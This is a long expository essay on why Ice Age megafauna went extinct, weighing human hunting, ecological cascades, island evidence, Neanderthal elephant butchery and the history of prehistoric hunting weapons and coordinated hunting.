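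No one has found an infection that wiped out the mammoths. It would have had to kill animals as different as elephants, sloths and horses while sparing most small mammals, and other infections would have had to do the same in Australia and on one island after another. When people brought rinderpest, a cattle disease, to eastern Africa in the late nineteenth century, it killed huge numbers of buffalo and wildebeest, but both species recovered. Disease may still have contributed to the extinctions, but there is little direct evidence for it on the continents.

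### Why cascades still need hunting

Cascades don't easily explain why the losses fell so heavily on large animals. Fires, thicker woods and new infections also harm mice, lizards and beetles, yet fewer than 1% of the smallest mammal species died out. Large animals breed more slowly, so they recover less easily from any disaster. That would make their losses somewhat heavier, but probably not this much heavier in forests, deserts and grasslands alike.

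A cascade explains how one loss leads to others, but something has to cause the first loss. Changes in vegetation alone also cannot explain why the losses began at such different times on different landmasses, whereas the arrival of people can.

Owen-Smith argues that hunting starts the cascade. Hunters remove the slowest-breeding animals, which explains the size bias and timing of the extinctions, and the change in vegetation then drives some of the other species extinct. A fixed yearly kill also becomes more dangerous as habitat shrinks, whether from the cascade or from climate change. Whitney-Smith proposed second-order predation as an alternative to overkill, but people could have killed both predators and prey.

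If hunting some species led to the loss of others, people need not have hunted every species that disappeared, and the lack of kill sites for many of them is less surprising. But this explanation is harder to test than hunting alone, because almost any extinction could be blamed on some earlier loss. It is most convincing where researchers can identify what an animal depended on and show that this disappeared first.

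### Effects on today's food webs

The losses still affect which animals eat which. In April 2026, Chia Hsieh, Lydia Beaudrot and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of predators and prey among more than 440 mammal species at 389 tropical and subtropical sites in the Americas, Africa and Asia. Food webs in the Americas have fewer and smaller prey, according to Michigan State University's *Giants that vanished 10,000 years ago triggered ripple effects*. Predators there also eat a narrower range of prey and overlap less in what they eat. The heavier past extinctions in the Americas helped to explain these differences, which present-day conditions such as weather did not fully account for.

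The 389 sites, like the 229 regions that Sandom's team compared, are not independent tests, but the mechanism is plausible. *After the mammoths* explains that large mammals have feeding links with more species than small ones do, so their loss removed more links than the number of extinct species would suggest. An earlier study of tropical forests, *Geographic differences in body size distributions underlie food web connectance*, found that the range of body sizes among a site's mammals best predicted how connected its food web was. Ranges were narrower in regions with more past extinctions, while present-day hunting and human density had no detectable effect.

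Plants changed as the animals they had evolved to resist died out. Dantas and Pausas (2022) found in *The legacy of the extinct Neotropical megafauna on plants and biomes* that past browsing and grazing, especially by giant animals that are now extinct, helps explain where plants in South and Central America have spines, latex or dense wood today.

If people caused most of these extinctions, they also changed what predators ate more than 10,000 years later. They could not have foreseen this and had no reason to want it. Elephants turn woodland into savanna without planning to, and people with spears and fire could change a continent's ecosystems with as little understanding of the result.

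## Earlier humans and islands: cases that separate brains from impact

If individual intelligence explains human dominance, groups of people with similar brains should have had similar effects on the animals around them. *Homo sapiens* before the extinctions began, the Neanderthals, and the settlers of islands at different dates provide natural experiments for testing this. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. The small-bodied hominins of Flores had brains about a third the size of a living person's and still made stone tools.

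### Modern brains long before the extinctions

The oldest skulls that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains as large as people's brains today. The worldwide rate of mammal extinctions first rose sharply between 63,800 and 32,200 years ago, according to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. People with modern-sized brains therefore lived for more than 230,000 years, or roughly 8,000 generations, before extinctions accelerated.

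The mammal extinction rate rose again between 16,000 and 9,500 years ago, between 2,300 and 600 years ago, and in the past two centuries, though human brains were no larger at the last of these increases than at the first. The rate is now about 1,700 times what it was at the start of the Late Pleistocene. The 351 mammal extinctions since then would have taken about 1.75 million years at that early rate, but would take only 810 years at the present rate.

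Geography explains part of the delay. *Homo sapiens* spent most of its first 200,000 years in Africa, among animals that had lived alongside hominins for millions of years. Some groups reached the eastern Mediterranean by about 180,000 years ago, but people spread widely across Asia and into Australia only much later. Any explanation of the delay also has to cover why people took so long to spread beyond Africa.

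There may have been too few people to kill animals faster than the animals could breed. Or people may have lacked the necessary equipment, such as boats or weapons that kill from a distance. These explanations are compatible, since better equipment feeds more people.

A third possibility is that the mind changed in a way that skull size does not reveal. The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the human brain. Some reorganisation is plausible, because early *Homo sapiens* skulls were long and low, and the rounder modern shape became established only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But people in South Africa were engraving ochre and making shell beads well before 50,000 years ago. The ancestors of some southern African peoples also began to separate from those of other living people more than 200,000 years ago. Since all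 living populations share the same basic abilities, a mutation as late as Klein proposes would have had to spread through all of them after that separation began.

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* notes that some scholars count the wave of extinctions as evidence of a fundamental change in human behaviour. That may be reasonable, but the same extinctions cannot also confirm that a cognitive change caused them. There is little independent evidence for a late change in the brain, and a growing population with better equipment is the simpler explanation.

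### Neanderthals and the elephants of Neumark-Nord

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of living people, and they killed animals bigger than any mammoth. The straight-tusked elephant lived in Europe and western Asia from about 800,000 to 100,000 years ago, and large males weighed up to 13 tonnes. For *Hunting and processing of straight-tusked elephants 125.000 years ago* (2023), Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and colleagues studied 3,122 bones and teeth from at least 57 of these elephants. An earlier team had rescued the remains from a coal mine on the site of a former lake at Neumark-Nord in Germany.

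Nearly every group of bones had cut marks. Neanderthals had butchered the carcasses while they were fresh, removing even the fatty cushions in the feet. Wolves and hyenas left few tooth marks. The elephants' ages suggest hunting. Researchers could determine the age at death of 35 elephants, and 94% of them were over 25. Natural deaths would have included many calves. Adult males were also unusually common, and if they lived alone, as male elephants mostly do today, hunters could have approached them without facing a herd. Archaeologists have no comparable record of ages for the mammoths at Clovis sites.

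One 10-tonne male elephant would have fed 25 people for about three months. The team therefore think that Neanderthals stored food or lived in groups larger than 25, the usual estimate of their maximum group size. A later paper, *Widespread evidence for elephant exploitation by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* (Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and Roebroeks, 2023), reported elephant butchery at two more sites on the North European plain.

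Neanderthals lived around the Neumark-Nord lakes almost continuously for about 2,000 years, according to *Life histories of straight-tusked elephants from the Last Interglacial Neanderthal site*. Yet elephant bones also occur in later layers there, so the hunters had not cleared the area. Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues estimate that the Neanderthals killed one elephant every five or six years, based on 52 animals over the 300 years in which the main layer formed. Elsewhere in the paper, the team assigns only 36 animals to that layer, which would mean about one every eight years. Mining destroyed the remains of an unknown number of others.

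Even the higher rate was probably sustainable. With a maximum growth rate of 5% a year, a population with room for only about 15 elephants could replace one loss every five or six years. Killing lone males also prevents few births, because the remaining males can father the calves. Neanderthals clearly had the skill to kill elephants, but eliminating a species takes enough hunters to kill the animals faster than they breed.

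Neanderthals were probably too few for that in most places. Their genomes have little diversity, and most estimates of their effective population are in the low thousands. One woman from the Altai mountains of Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings. The actual population was larger, perhaps tens of thousands across their range. Low diversity can also result when a larger population splits into isolated groups, and genomes from Siberia may be a poor guide to how many Neanderthals lived in a rich German lakeland in a warm period. Neanderthals may also have depleted prey locally, since there is some evidence that they overhunted certain species in the Levant, but nothing comparable to the later extinctions followed.

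Researchers dispute whether Neanderthals also thought differently. Neanderthals made glue from birch bark, built rings of broken stalagmites deep in a French cave and apparently wore eagle talons. Mineral crusts over painted marks in three Spanish caves were dated to more than 64,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* is known to have lived there, but other researchers question the dates. Neanderthal brains, however, were longer and lower than ours, with a relatively small cerebellum. In laboratory experiments, the usual modern version of the gene *TKTL1* produced more of the cells that generate neurons than the Neanderthal version did, though a few living people carry the Neanderthal version. This evidence doesn't rule out a difference in intelligence, so ability may have differed even though the comparison holds brain size constant.

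### Africa's long decline

Hominins with much smaller brains than ours may already have driven other species to extinction. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) examined the region's carnivore fossils from the last four million years and found that large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew and as the vegetation changed. According to *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, the number of carnivore species there peaked between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago and then gradually fell.

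Competition for meat could explain this. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues that early hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals themselves, rather than only stealing other predators' kills. A better diet would have let hominin numbers grow, leaving less prey for other predators.

If Faurby's team are right, hominins' effect on other animals increased as their brains grew over millions of years, which would support the view that intelligence mattered. But because hominin brains grew for much of that time, their size would correlate with almost anything else that changed steadily. Africa's giant plant-eaters were also declining, and the carnivores that preyed on the young of these animals would have suffered regardless of what hominins did.

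The decline of Africa's giant plant-eaters does not match the timing of human evolution. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018) studied plant-eater communities in eastern Africa over the past seven million years and found that megaherbivores began a steady decline about 4.6 million years ago. The only hominin known from that time is *Ardipithecus*, a small-brained, ape-like animal with no stone tools (ASU News, *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals*, 2018). The rate of loss did not change significantly when hominins with tools and larger brains appeared.

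*Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* explains how the number of giant herbivore species could fall without hunters. That number depends on how quickly new species form as well as on how quickly old ones die out. The paper's estimates of both rates come from 3,327 fossil finds of 396 species of elephants and hoofed mammals, covering 23 million years. As Africa became drier, extinction rates roughly tripled for animals of all sizes. At the driest times, species under 45 kg died out about 15% faster than species over 1,000 kg, but they also produced new species 2.2 times as fast, so the small animals replaced more of their losses.

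Hauffe, Cantalapiedra and Silvestro (2024), in *Trait-mediated speciation and human-driven extinctions in proboscideans*, argue that humans, including early ones, drove extinctions among elephants and their relatives. All three also worked on the 2026 study of Africa. The positions are partly compatible, since the African study allows that human hunting contributed to particular extinctions. It also found no bias towards large species among Africa's extinctions of the last 130,000 years. *Homo sapiens* lived there throughout that period, with the same brains as the people who later reached Australia and the Americas, where extinctions fell most heavily on the largest animals.

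### Islands settled early and late

Human impact should show up quickly on islands, because their small, isolated animal populations are easily lost. In *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival*, Louys, Braje and colleagues compiled records from the islands that hominins are known to have reached before the Holocene. They counted a loss as possibly linked to hominins if the species disappeared within about 5,000 years of their arrival. The table gives some of their results, along with the figure they cite for islands that people settled much later.

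| Settlers | Islands | Losses that may coincide with arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Hominins before *Homo sapiens* | Luzon, Sulawesi and Crete | Seven species in total |
| Hominins before *Homo sapiens* | Flores and Sardinia | None |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | Timor | A crane |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | California Channel Islands | Two mammoths and a vole |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | Flores | An elephant relative, three birds and *Homo floresiensis* |
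| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | Cyprus and Kume (Japan) | All recorded extinctions |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Holocene | More than 40 Pacific islands | Almost half of bird species on average |

Louys and colleagues conclude that the destruction of island wildlife is a recent product of culture, not an inherent human tendency. Early settlers often got most of their food from the sea. On the Channel Islands, there is no sign that they hunted mammoths. On Okinawa, people hunted wild boar so heavily that the animals became smaller, but the boar grew larger again after people turned to shellfish. In Live Science's *Hobbits and other early humans not 'destructive agents' of extinction, scientists find*, team member Ross MacPhee answered "Culture, culture, culture" when asked why modern humans cause so many more extinctions than earlier ones did.

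The dates are too poor to support strong conclusions. Most of the species have no directly dated remains, and Louys's team acknowledge that they would have had to discard most of the islands if they had applied ordinary quality standards. Where reliable dates were lacking, they treated human impact as unsupported, so a poorly dated island counts in favour of their conclusion. The palaeontologist Julian Hume, who was not involved, told Live Science that fossils preserve badly on islands and that finding little evidence of hunting does not mean there was none.

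Two revisions show how much the results depend on dating. On Flores, a dwarf elephant relative and a giant tortoise seemed to have vanished about 900,000 years ago, soon enough after hominins arrived to suggest a link. *An integrative geochronological framework for the Pleistocene So'a basin (Flores, Indonesia)* (van den Bergh, Alloway and Storey, 2022) moved their last appearance back to about 1.3 million years ago, before the first hominins or at about the same time. On Sulawesi, Louys's team used a hominin arrival date of between 194,000 and 118,000 years ago. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* cites evidence that hominins were on the island by perhaps 1.48 million years ago. If so, the two Sulawesi losses among the seven probably did not coincide with the first arrival.

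A larger analysis, *Dwarfism and gigantism drive human-mediated extinctions on islands*, by Rozzi, Lomolino and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about *Homo sapiens*. It used more than 7,800 fossil finds from 182 present and former islands, spanning 23 million years. Mammals that shared an island with *Homo sapiens* died out about 17 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 6 to 43 times. Those that shared an island with earlier hominins died out about twice as fast as before, but the range of 0.7 to 4.8 times includes no effect.

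These results conflict less than they appear to. Rozzi's team combined early and recent settlement by *Homo sapiens*, and the extinction rate on islands rose most steeply about 2,000 years ago. The first large increase the team found, about 100,000 years ago, is harder to attribute to *Homo sapiens* because it came before the species settled the islands of South-East and East Asia. Both teams found little effect from earlier hominins.

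But the damage began before farming. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* links the arrival of hunter-gatherers on Mediterranean islands to the loss of 88.9% of the mammal species found only there, around the end of the last ice age.

### New Zealand's moas

New Zealand is the clearest case of people eliminating large animals, and it took very few people. The nine species of moa were doing well when Polynesians arrived in the late thirteenth century. *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014) used radiocarbon dates and DNA from 281 birds, mostly from the last 4,000 years, and found no decline before then that would suggest a natural cause of extinction.

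Eggshells from camps on New Zealand's South Island show that people began hunting moas there after a volcanic eruption in about 1314, according to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (2014). Moas had disappeared from the island's lowlands by the end of that century, and the last ones had probably died by 1425.

*An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), by Richard Holdaway and colleagues, estimates that no more than 2,000 people lived in New Zealand before moas disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The population density never exceeded about one person per 100 square kilometres. If each person made one kill a year, 2,000 people would kill as many animals as the hunters in the earlier example, who eliminated the slow-breeding species within a century.

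Fire and introduced dogs and rats added to the pressure of hunting. The settlers could also eat seals and seabirds, so they would not have starved as moas became rare. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* describes how the loss of such easy prey contributed to warfare and the building of fortified villages. The Polynesians dominated the moas but did not control the consequences, which included food shortages for their own descendants.

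Low numbers alone cannot explain why Neanderthals caused so few extinctions. If 50,000 Neanderthals had lived across five million square kilometres, their average density would have equalled the maximum human density in New Zealand while the moas were being wiped out. The moas had never met a mammalian hunter and had nowhere else to go, whereas Europe's elephants had long experience of hominins and could recolonise an area from elsewhere.

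### How far the comparisons can separate brains from impact

The best comparison is between early and late *Homo sapiens* on islands, because both belonged to the same species and had brains of the same size. On Timor, which people reached about 46,000 years ago, only one known extinction may have coincided with their arrival. Polynesians later eliminated nine species of moa and at least 25 other vertebrate species. Modern intelligence alone was therefore not enough to cause extinctions on that scale.

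The animals themselves may partly explain the difference in outcomes. Louys and colleagues note that, apart from elephants and tortoises, islands tend to favour species that breed quickly, so many had few large, slow-breeding animals to lose. New Zealand had many such animals. Small birds may also have vanished from Timor without leaving fossils.

Neanderthals are a harder case because they never reached Australia or the Americas, so we don't know how they would have affected the animals there, which had no experience of hominins. Eurasia is a fairer test, since Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* hunted many of the same species there, and most of the species losses came after *Homo sapiens* arrived. This suggests that the newcomers differed in some important way. But they may have had greater numbers and better equipment as well as different minds, and the climate was changing too.

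Van den Bergh and colleagues report that small-brained hominins on Flores lived among a stable community of large animals for about a million years, until *Homo sapiens* arrived 46,000 years ago. This fits the idea that humans needed larger brains to have a major impact on other species. But no small-brained hominin ever had advanced weapons or lived in large numbers, so the case cannot separate the effect of brain size from the effects of weapons and population size.

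A single extinction does not require intelligence. On the Japanese island of Miyako, a native deer survived the arrival of people but disappeared around the time they introduced pigs. Louys's team think that introduced animals did more damage to island wildlife than overhunting did. The worldwide pattern probably did require human intelligence, though, because pigs could not have reached so many remote islands without people to build boats.

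## Tools and coordination in hunting

The *Homo sapiens* who spread across the world may have had better equipment than their own ancestors and Neanderthals. Weapons affect how close hunters must get to an animal, how likely they are to be hurt, how many animals they can kill in one encounter and which species are worth hunting.

The least obvious effect of new weapons is on which species people hunt. Suppose ten hunters need two days to find and attack a mammoth that would yield 2,000 kg of food. If they succeed one time in 50, an attempt brings in 40 kg on average, or 2 kg per hunter per day. If each could get 3 kg a day from deer and plants, they do better to leave mammoths alone. A weapon that raises their success to one time in ten raises the average to 10 kg per hunter per day, which makes mammoths worth hunting. New weapons can therefore endanger a species that earlier hunters ignored.

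### Spears

The oldest known spear is a broken yew tip from Clacton-on-Sea in England, about 400,000 years old. The oldest complete spears come from Schöningen in Germany, where hunters left them on a lakeshore among the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. Earlier estimates of their age, first 400,000 years and then 300,000, relied on other layers in the mine where the spears were found. Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior*, instead dated fossils from the layer that held the spears. The amino acids in living things' proteins are almost all left-handed, but after death they slowly turn into right-handed ones, so the ratio between the two indicates age. The ratio in four lids from freshwater snail shells pointed to about 200,000 years, which would make the hunters Neanderthals.

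Thrusting a spear brings the hunter within reach of horns, hooves and tusks. Throwing it is safer, but an influential review of recent hunting peoples put the useful range of a thrown spear at only 5 to 10 metres. Milks, Parker and Pope (2019), in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, asked six trained javelin athletes to throw replicas of a Schöningen spear at a hay bale. They hit it with 58% of throws from 5 metres, 25% from 10 and 15 metres, 17% from 20 metres and none from 25 metres. Javelin athletes train for distance more than aim, so people who had hunted with spears since childhood would probably have done better. The Schöningen hunters also had throwing sticks. *A double-pointed wooden throwing stick from Schöningen, Germany* cites a report that Aboriginal Tasmanians threw similar sticks 37 metres.

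A stone tip's sharp edges cut through hide, and the tip often breaks inside the animal, which makes the bleeding worse. *An Experimental Investigation of the Functional Hypothesis and Evolutionary Advantage* describes 500,000-year-old stone points from Kathu Pan in South Africa as spear tips, based on how they broke and wore. Other specialists dispute this reading of the damage. A piece of a stone point lodged in the neck bone of a wild ass at Umm el Tlel in Syria, more than 50,000 years old, is much stronger evidence of a stone-tipped weapon.

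### Spear-throwers, bows and poison

A spear-thrower, or atlatl, is a stick with a hook at one end that holds the butt of a light spear called a dart. It extends the thrower's arm, so the dart flies faster and further (Nautilus, *The Emergence of a Deadly Hunting Technology in Prehistoric North America*, 2026).

The oldest definite spear-thrower hooks are about 20,000 years old, but most spear-throwers have rotted away. Coppe, Taipale and Rots (2023), in *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower*, looked for evidence in stone weapon points instead. Each type of weapon strikes at a different range of angles and energies, so it produces different proportions of each type of break. The team made replica points, launched them in different ways and compared the breaks with those on 17 points from Maisières-Canal in Belgium. Darts from a spear-thrower gave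 the closest match, which puts the device in use 31,000 years ago.

The oldest surviving arrows come from northern Germany and are about 12,000 years old. Many archaeologists think the bow is much older, mainly because they have found stone points that seem too small for a spear. *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?* (Plisson, Kharevich and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may have used arrows 80,000 years ago. But a point's size and damage are poor guides to whether it was an arrowhead or a spear point. For *Homo sapiens could have hunted with bow and arrow* (2025), Kitagawa, Tejero and colleagues shot bone and antler points from bows and spear-throwers, then tested whether statistical models could distinguish the arrowheads from the spear points. The models misclassified arrowheads as spear points 86% of the time. The team conclude only that hunters may have had bows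 40,000 to 35,000 years ago.

The main gain from these newer weapons is freedom in how to hunt. Coppe and colleagues explain that spear hunters usually have to trap an animal first, by working together or using features of the land. With a dart or an arrow, one person can hunt alone on an open plain. They add that this does not always bring in more meat. The newer weapons do not necessarily hit harder than hand-thrown spears. In the javelin trial, aimed spears landed with an average energy of 108 joules. In Kitagawa's tests, an experienced thrower reached 124 joules with a spear-thrower and only 51 with a bow.

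Poison makes the force of the blow matter much less. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa* (Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard, 2026) reports a toxic plant compound on five of ten small quartz points, about 60,000 years old, from a South African rock shelter. The chemical match was good for two of the five and weaker for the other three. The same compound is on poisoned arrows that a traveller collected in the region in the 1770s. Before this, the oldest direct evidence of poisoned arrows was about 7,000 years old.

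A small arrow can carry enough poison to bring down a large animal, but the poison takes time to work. Hunters in southern Africa have sometimes tracked a wounded animal for a day or more while they waited. They have to know the plant, the dose and how the animal will behave. Isaksson and colleagues take this as a sign of planning and causal reasoning, though a hunter could also learn it from others without having worked it out.

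Traps kill while the hunter is elsewhere, so they carry almost no risk. Snares rot, so the evidence for early ones is indirect. At Sibudu Cave in South Africa, people about 65,000 years ago ate many small forest antelope, which are hard to spear but easy to snare. Dogs can find prey by smell and hold it at bay until people arrive. A dog buried with two people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany about 14,200 years ago is one of the oldest that most specialists accept as a dog.

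| Method | Early firm evidence (years ago) | Older, disputed or indirect evidence (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden spear | 400,000 | 500,000 (hole in a horse's shoulder blade, England) |
| Stone-tipped spear | More than 50,000 | 500,000 (South Africa) |
| Spear-thrower | 20,000 (hooks); 31,000 (broken points) | 100,000 to 80,000 (Ethiopia) |
| Bow | 12,000 | 80,000 (Uzbekistan) |
| Poisoned weapon | 60,000 | None |
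| Trap | 9,000 (stone funnels, Jordan) | 65,000 (snares, South Africa) |
| Dog | 14,200 | More than 30,000 (Europe and Siberia) |

### Could a Clovis point kill a mammoth?

Archaeologists have tested Clovis points on dead elephants. Bruce Huckell thrust spears into an Indian elephant, and they went in 18.5 cm on average. Errett Callahan threw darts with a spear-thrower, or atlatl, and drove them 30 to 50 cm into an elephant named Ginsberg. Without the spear-thrower, the points went in only about 9 cm, and he concluded that "you can't kill an elephant with a Clovis spear without an atlatl". But Ginsberg's carcass had been frozen solid for two months, and ice crystals had probably softened the flesh.

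In *On the efficacy of Clovis fluted points for hunting proboscideans*, Eren, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that a point had to pass through 17 to 30 cm of wool, hide, fat and rib to enter a woolly mammoth's chest. They compared this with an earlier experiment in which they had shot seven forms of Clovis point into clay 210 times, at about the speed of a fast dart. The points penetrated 18.6 cm on average and 28.6 cm at most. Clay has no hide, hair or bone, so they doubted that Clovis points could reliably reach a mammoth's vital organs. They also noted that most Clovis points lack the impact breaks that are common on points from later bison kills. They acknowledge that their short shafts, only 71 cm long, are a weakness of the experiment. A real dart was probably more than two metres long, and the extra weight would have driven the point deeper.

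Kilby, Surovell and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence supports the efficacy of Clovis points for hunting proboscideans*, replied that Eren's team had used the wrong animal. Nobody has found a Clovis point with a woolly mammoth. The points occur with Columbian mammoths, which lived in milder climates and probably had much less wool and fat. Leaving out just the wool reduces the estimated depth a point had to reach to about 12 to 15 cm, so even an average shot into clay would have gone deep enough. According to Blaschke (2022), Kilby's team also found points with impact damage at every supposed Clovis kill site they examined. This could be true even if most points were undamaged, since a few broken tips at each site would be enough.

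Kilby's team point out that African hunters have killed elephants with spears, though usually with iron blades. The case for Clovis points as hunting weapons does not require every spear to reach the heart or lungs, because an elephant can also die of a gut wound if hunters are willing to follow it for days. Kilby's team have the better argument about the anatomy. But the tests used carcasses, which cannot charge at hunters, so they do not show how often such a hunt succeeded.

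In June 2026, Eren and other colleagues argued that Clovis hunters did not have the spear-thrower. According to Popular Archaeology's *Origin of atlatl hunting in North America* (2026), they collected 66 radiocarbon dates for preserved spear-throwers and darts from western North America. The ten oldest ranged from about 9,300 to 6,100 years ago. They used a statistical model to estimate from these that the device first appeared there about 10,000 years ago, some 2,700 years after the latest Clovis site. If so, people in the Americas invented it independently.

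This estimate depends on wooden objects that happened to survive. In Europe, the oldest hooks are more than 10,000 years younger than the broken points from Maisières-Canal, so a model based on hooks alone could easily have missed a third of the spear-thrower's history there. Few wooden objects survive from the Clovis period. The 2026 study makes a good case that nobody has shown Clovis hunters using spear-throwers, but a weaker case that they had none.

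The clay tests imitated fast, light darts, so they lose much of their relevance if Clovis hunters had no such weapons. *Characterizing the American Upper Paleolithic* suggests that the large, sturdy points that spread through the Americas about 13,000 years ago tipped heavier thrusting or throwing spears. Byram, Lightfoot and Sunseri (2024), in *Clovis points and foreshafts under braced weapon compression*, propose that hunters used some of these points on pikes. A hunter braces the butt of a pike against the ground, and a charging animal's own weight drives it onto the point. People in historical times used pikes against lions, boars and grizzly bears, but no Clovis shaft survives to show whether Clovis hunters used them too.

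Elephant remains from Germany are better evidence than these experiments that simple spears were enough to hunt elephants. At Lehringen, excavators found a broken wooden spear with the remains of a straight-tusked elephant, the same giant species that Neanderthals butchered at Neumark-Nord. Neanderthals had no Clovis points and, as far as anyone knows, no spear-throwers.

### Clothing, boats and stored food

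Tools for making clothing may have mattered more than weapons, because they let hunters reach places where the animals had never met people. Fitted fur clothing let people survive Arctic winters, and the land route to America ran through the Arctic. The oldest known needles with eyes, from Siberia, date to about 40,000 years ago. People were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia before then, so they probably sewed by piercing hides with an awl.

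People must have crossed open sea to settle Australia at least 44,000 years ago, because it was never joined to Asia during the time of humans. Yet the oldest surviving boat, a pine dugout from the Netherlands, is only about 10,000 years old. Drifting on a mat of vegetation is one explanation for how a few hominins first reached Flores, but it is a poor explanation for Australia, where a lasting population probably needed hundreds of founders.

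Food storage changes which animals are worth killing. In the mammoth example, a band of 25 people who each eat 2 kg a day can use only 500 kg of the carcass if the rest spoils after ten days. The average return then falls from 10 kg to 2.5 kg a day, less than the hunters would get from deer and plants. If they can dry, smoke or freeze the meat, the mammoth is again the better choice. Stored food also keeps more people alive through the winter, so there are more hunters in spring. But dried meat leaves almost no trace. Ice-age villages in Ukraine have pits full of bones that may have been meat stores, but archaeologists can rarely prove what a pit was for.

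### Hunting together

Coordination means several agents doing different things toward one result. Ten people are coordinating if five of them chase a deer towards five others who wait with spears, but not if each stalks a separate deer.

Hutson and colleagues find that hunters at Schöningen repeatedly ambushed whole family groups of horses, and infer that they must have worked as a team. The inference is reasonable, since a lone hunter could hardly have killed several horses before the others fled. But the site preserves no record of how many hunters there were or what each did.

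The evidence for later drives is clearer because the hunters built structures for them. People built thousands of stone funnels across the deserts of the Middle East. Pilots in the 1920s named them kites. Two low walls, often hundreds of metres long and sometimes several kilometres, converge on an enclosure with deep pits around its edge. Gazelles tend to run along a low wall instead of jumping it, so a few people behind the herd could steer it to others waiting at the pits. Kites in Jordan date from about 9,000 years ago. Building one took many people a long time, but they could use it for years.

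A drive greatly increases the number of kills per encounter. At the Olsen-Chubbuck site in Colorado, about 10,000 years ago, hunters stampeded a herd of bison into a gully and killed roughly 190 of them. They fully butchered most of the animals but left some at the bottom almost untouched. In the earlier example of a slow-breeding species, killing 2,000 animals a year wiped out the population within a century. Eleven drives of this size a year would have killed that many.

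Hunters also coordinate after the kill, by sharing meat. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men who went after large game came home without any on about 97% of days. At that rate, a man hunting alone would have a 40% chance of going 30 days without a kill. If ten such men hunt separately and share, the chance that all of them fail for 30 days is about one in 9,000. Sharing therefore makes big game a practical source of food for people who could not survive on their own kills. Division of labour also helps, because other members of the band bring in plants, honey and small animals on days when the hunters fail.

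### Chimpanzees and the size of human networks

Chimpanzees also hunt in groups, mostly for monkeys. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, the primatologist Christophe Boesch described hunts in which one chimpanzee drives the monkeys through the trees, others block their escape and another waits ahead. This is coordination by the definition above. Other researchers think that each chimpanzee may simply take the best position still open to it, with no shared plan. Both explanations predict the same movements, so it is hard to tell which is right by watching the animals.

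Chimpanzees can hunt well enough to deplete their prey. At Ngogo in Uganda, where an unusually large community lives, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by almost 90% between the mid-1970s and 2007. Chimpanzee hunting was probably the main cause, though disease may have contributed. The chimpanzees hunted without spears, bows or dogs, and they could not then move into grassland or cross a sea to hunt something else.

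Humans interact with far more members of their own species than chimpanzees do. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Kim Hill and colleagues interviewed Hadza people and the Ache of Paraguay about their contacts with members of other bands. They used the answers and survival rates to estimate that a man may watch more than 300 other men make tools during his life. A male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. A human band is often no larger than a chimpanzee community, so most of the difference comes from the visits, marriages and rituals that link bands. Male chimpanzees stay in the community where they were born and often attack their neighbours.

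The Hadza and the Ache are modern peoples, and ice-age people may have had smaller networks where populations were sparse. Intelligence is also still part of the explanation, since keeping track of hundreds of relationships takes some mental ability. But a hunter who has watched 300 toolmakers has seen more ways to attach a point to a spear than an equally clever one who has watched 20, which may help techniques accumulate.

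### Wolves and ants

Wolves surround an elk in a way that looks planned. Muro and colleagues (2011) reproduced much of this behavior in a computer simulation with two rules. Each wolf runs towards the prey until it reaches a safe distance, then moves away from any other wolf at that distance. The simulated wolves encircled the prey without a leader or communication. Real wolves may think more than this, but they don't need to in order to encircle their prey.

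Individual ants are less intelligent than wolves, but through numbers and coordination ants can have larger effects on an ecosystem. People accidentally introduced the yellow crazy ant to Christmas Island, where it formed colonies that covered whole stretches of forest. The ants killed an estimated 10 to 15 million red land crabs, each many thousands of times heavier than an ant. The crabs had eaten most of the seedlings on the forest floor, and after they were gone, dense undergrowth grew up.

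The ants killed the crabs by spraying them with acid, as they do to other animals, and did not work out a new method. Leafcutter ants' fungus farming is at least as elaborate as a gazelle trap, but it evolved over tens of millions of years. People who see gazelles escape through a gap in a stone funnel can close the gap before the next hunt and tell their neighbours about it. Coordination can therefore produce dominance without much individual intelligence, but a species that relies on it alone acquires new methods only as fast as it evolves.

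### From hunting methods to extinctions

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* notes that Martin's original overkill hypothesis gave specialised weapons a leading role. Archaeologists have shown that most of these weapons and methods existed. Researchers infer that they caused extinctions, and that inference depends mainly on whether their arrival matches the timing of the extinctions.

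The bow arrived in western North America too late to contribute to the loss of mammoths. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* bases its date on 136 radiocarbon-dated spear-throwers, darts, bows and arrows, and mammoths had been gone from the region for thousands of years by then. The spear-thrower may also have come too late. Hominins used spears for more than 300,000 years before extinctions accelerated, so spears alone were not enough to eliminate the largest animals, though they may have been necessary for killing them.

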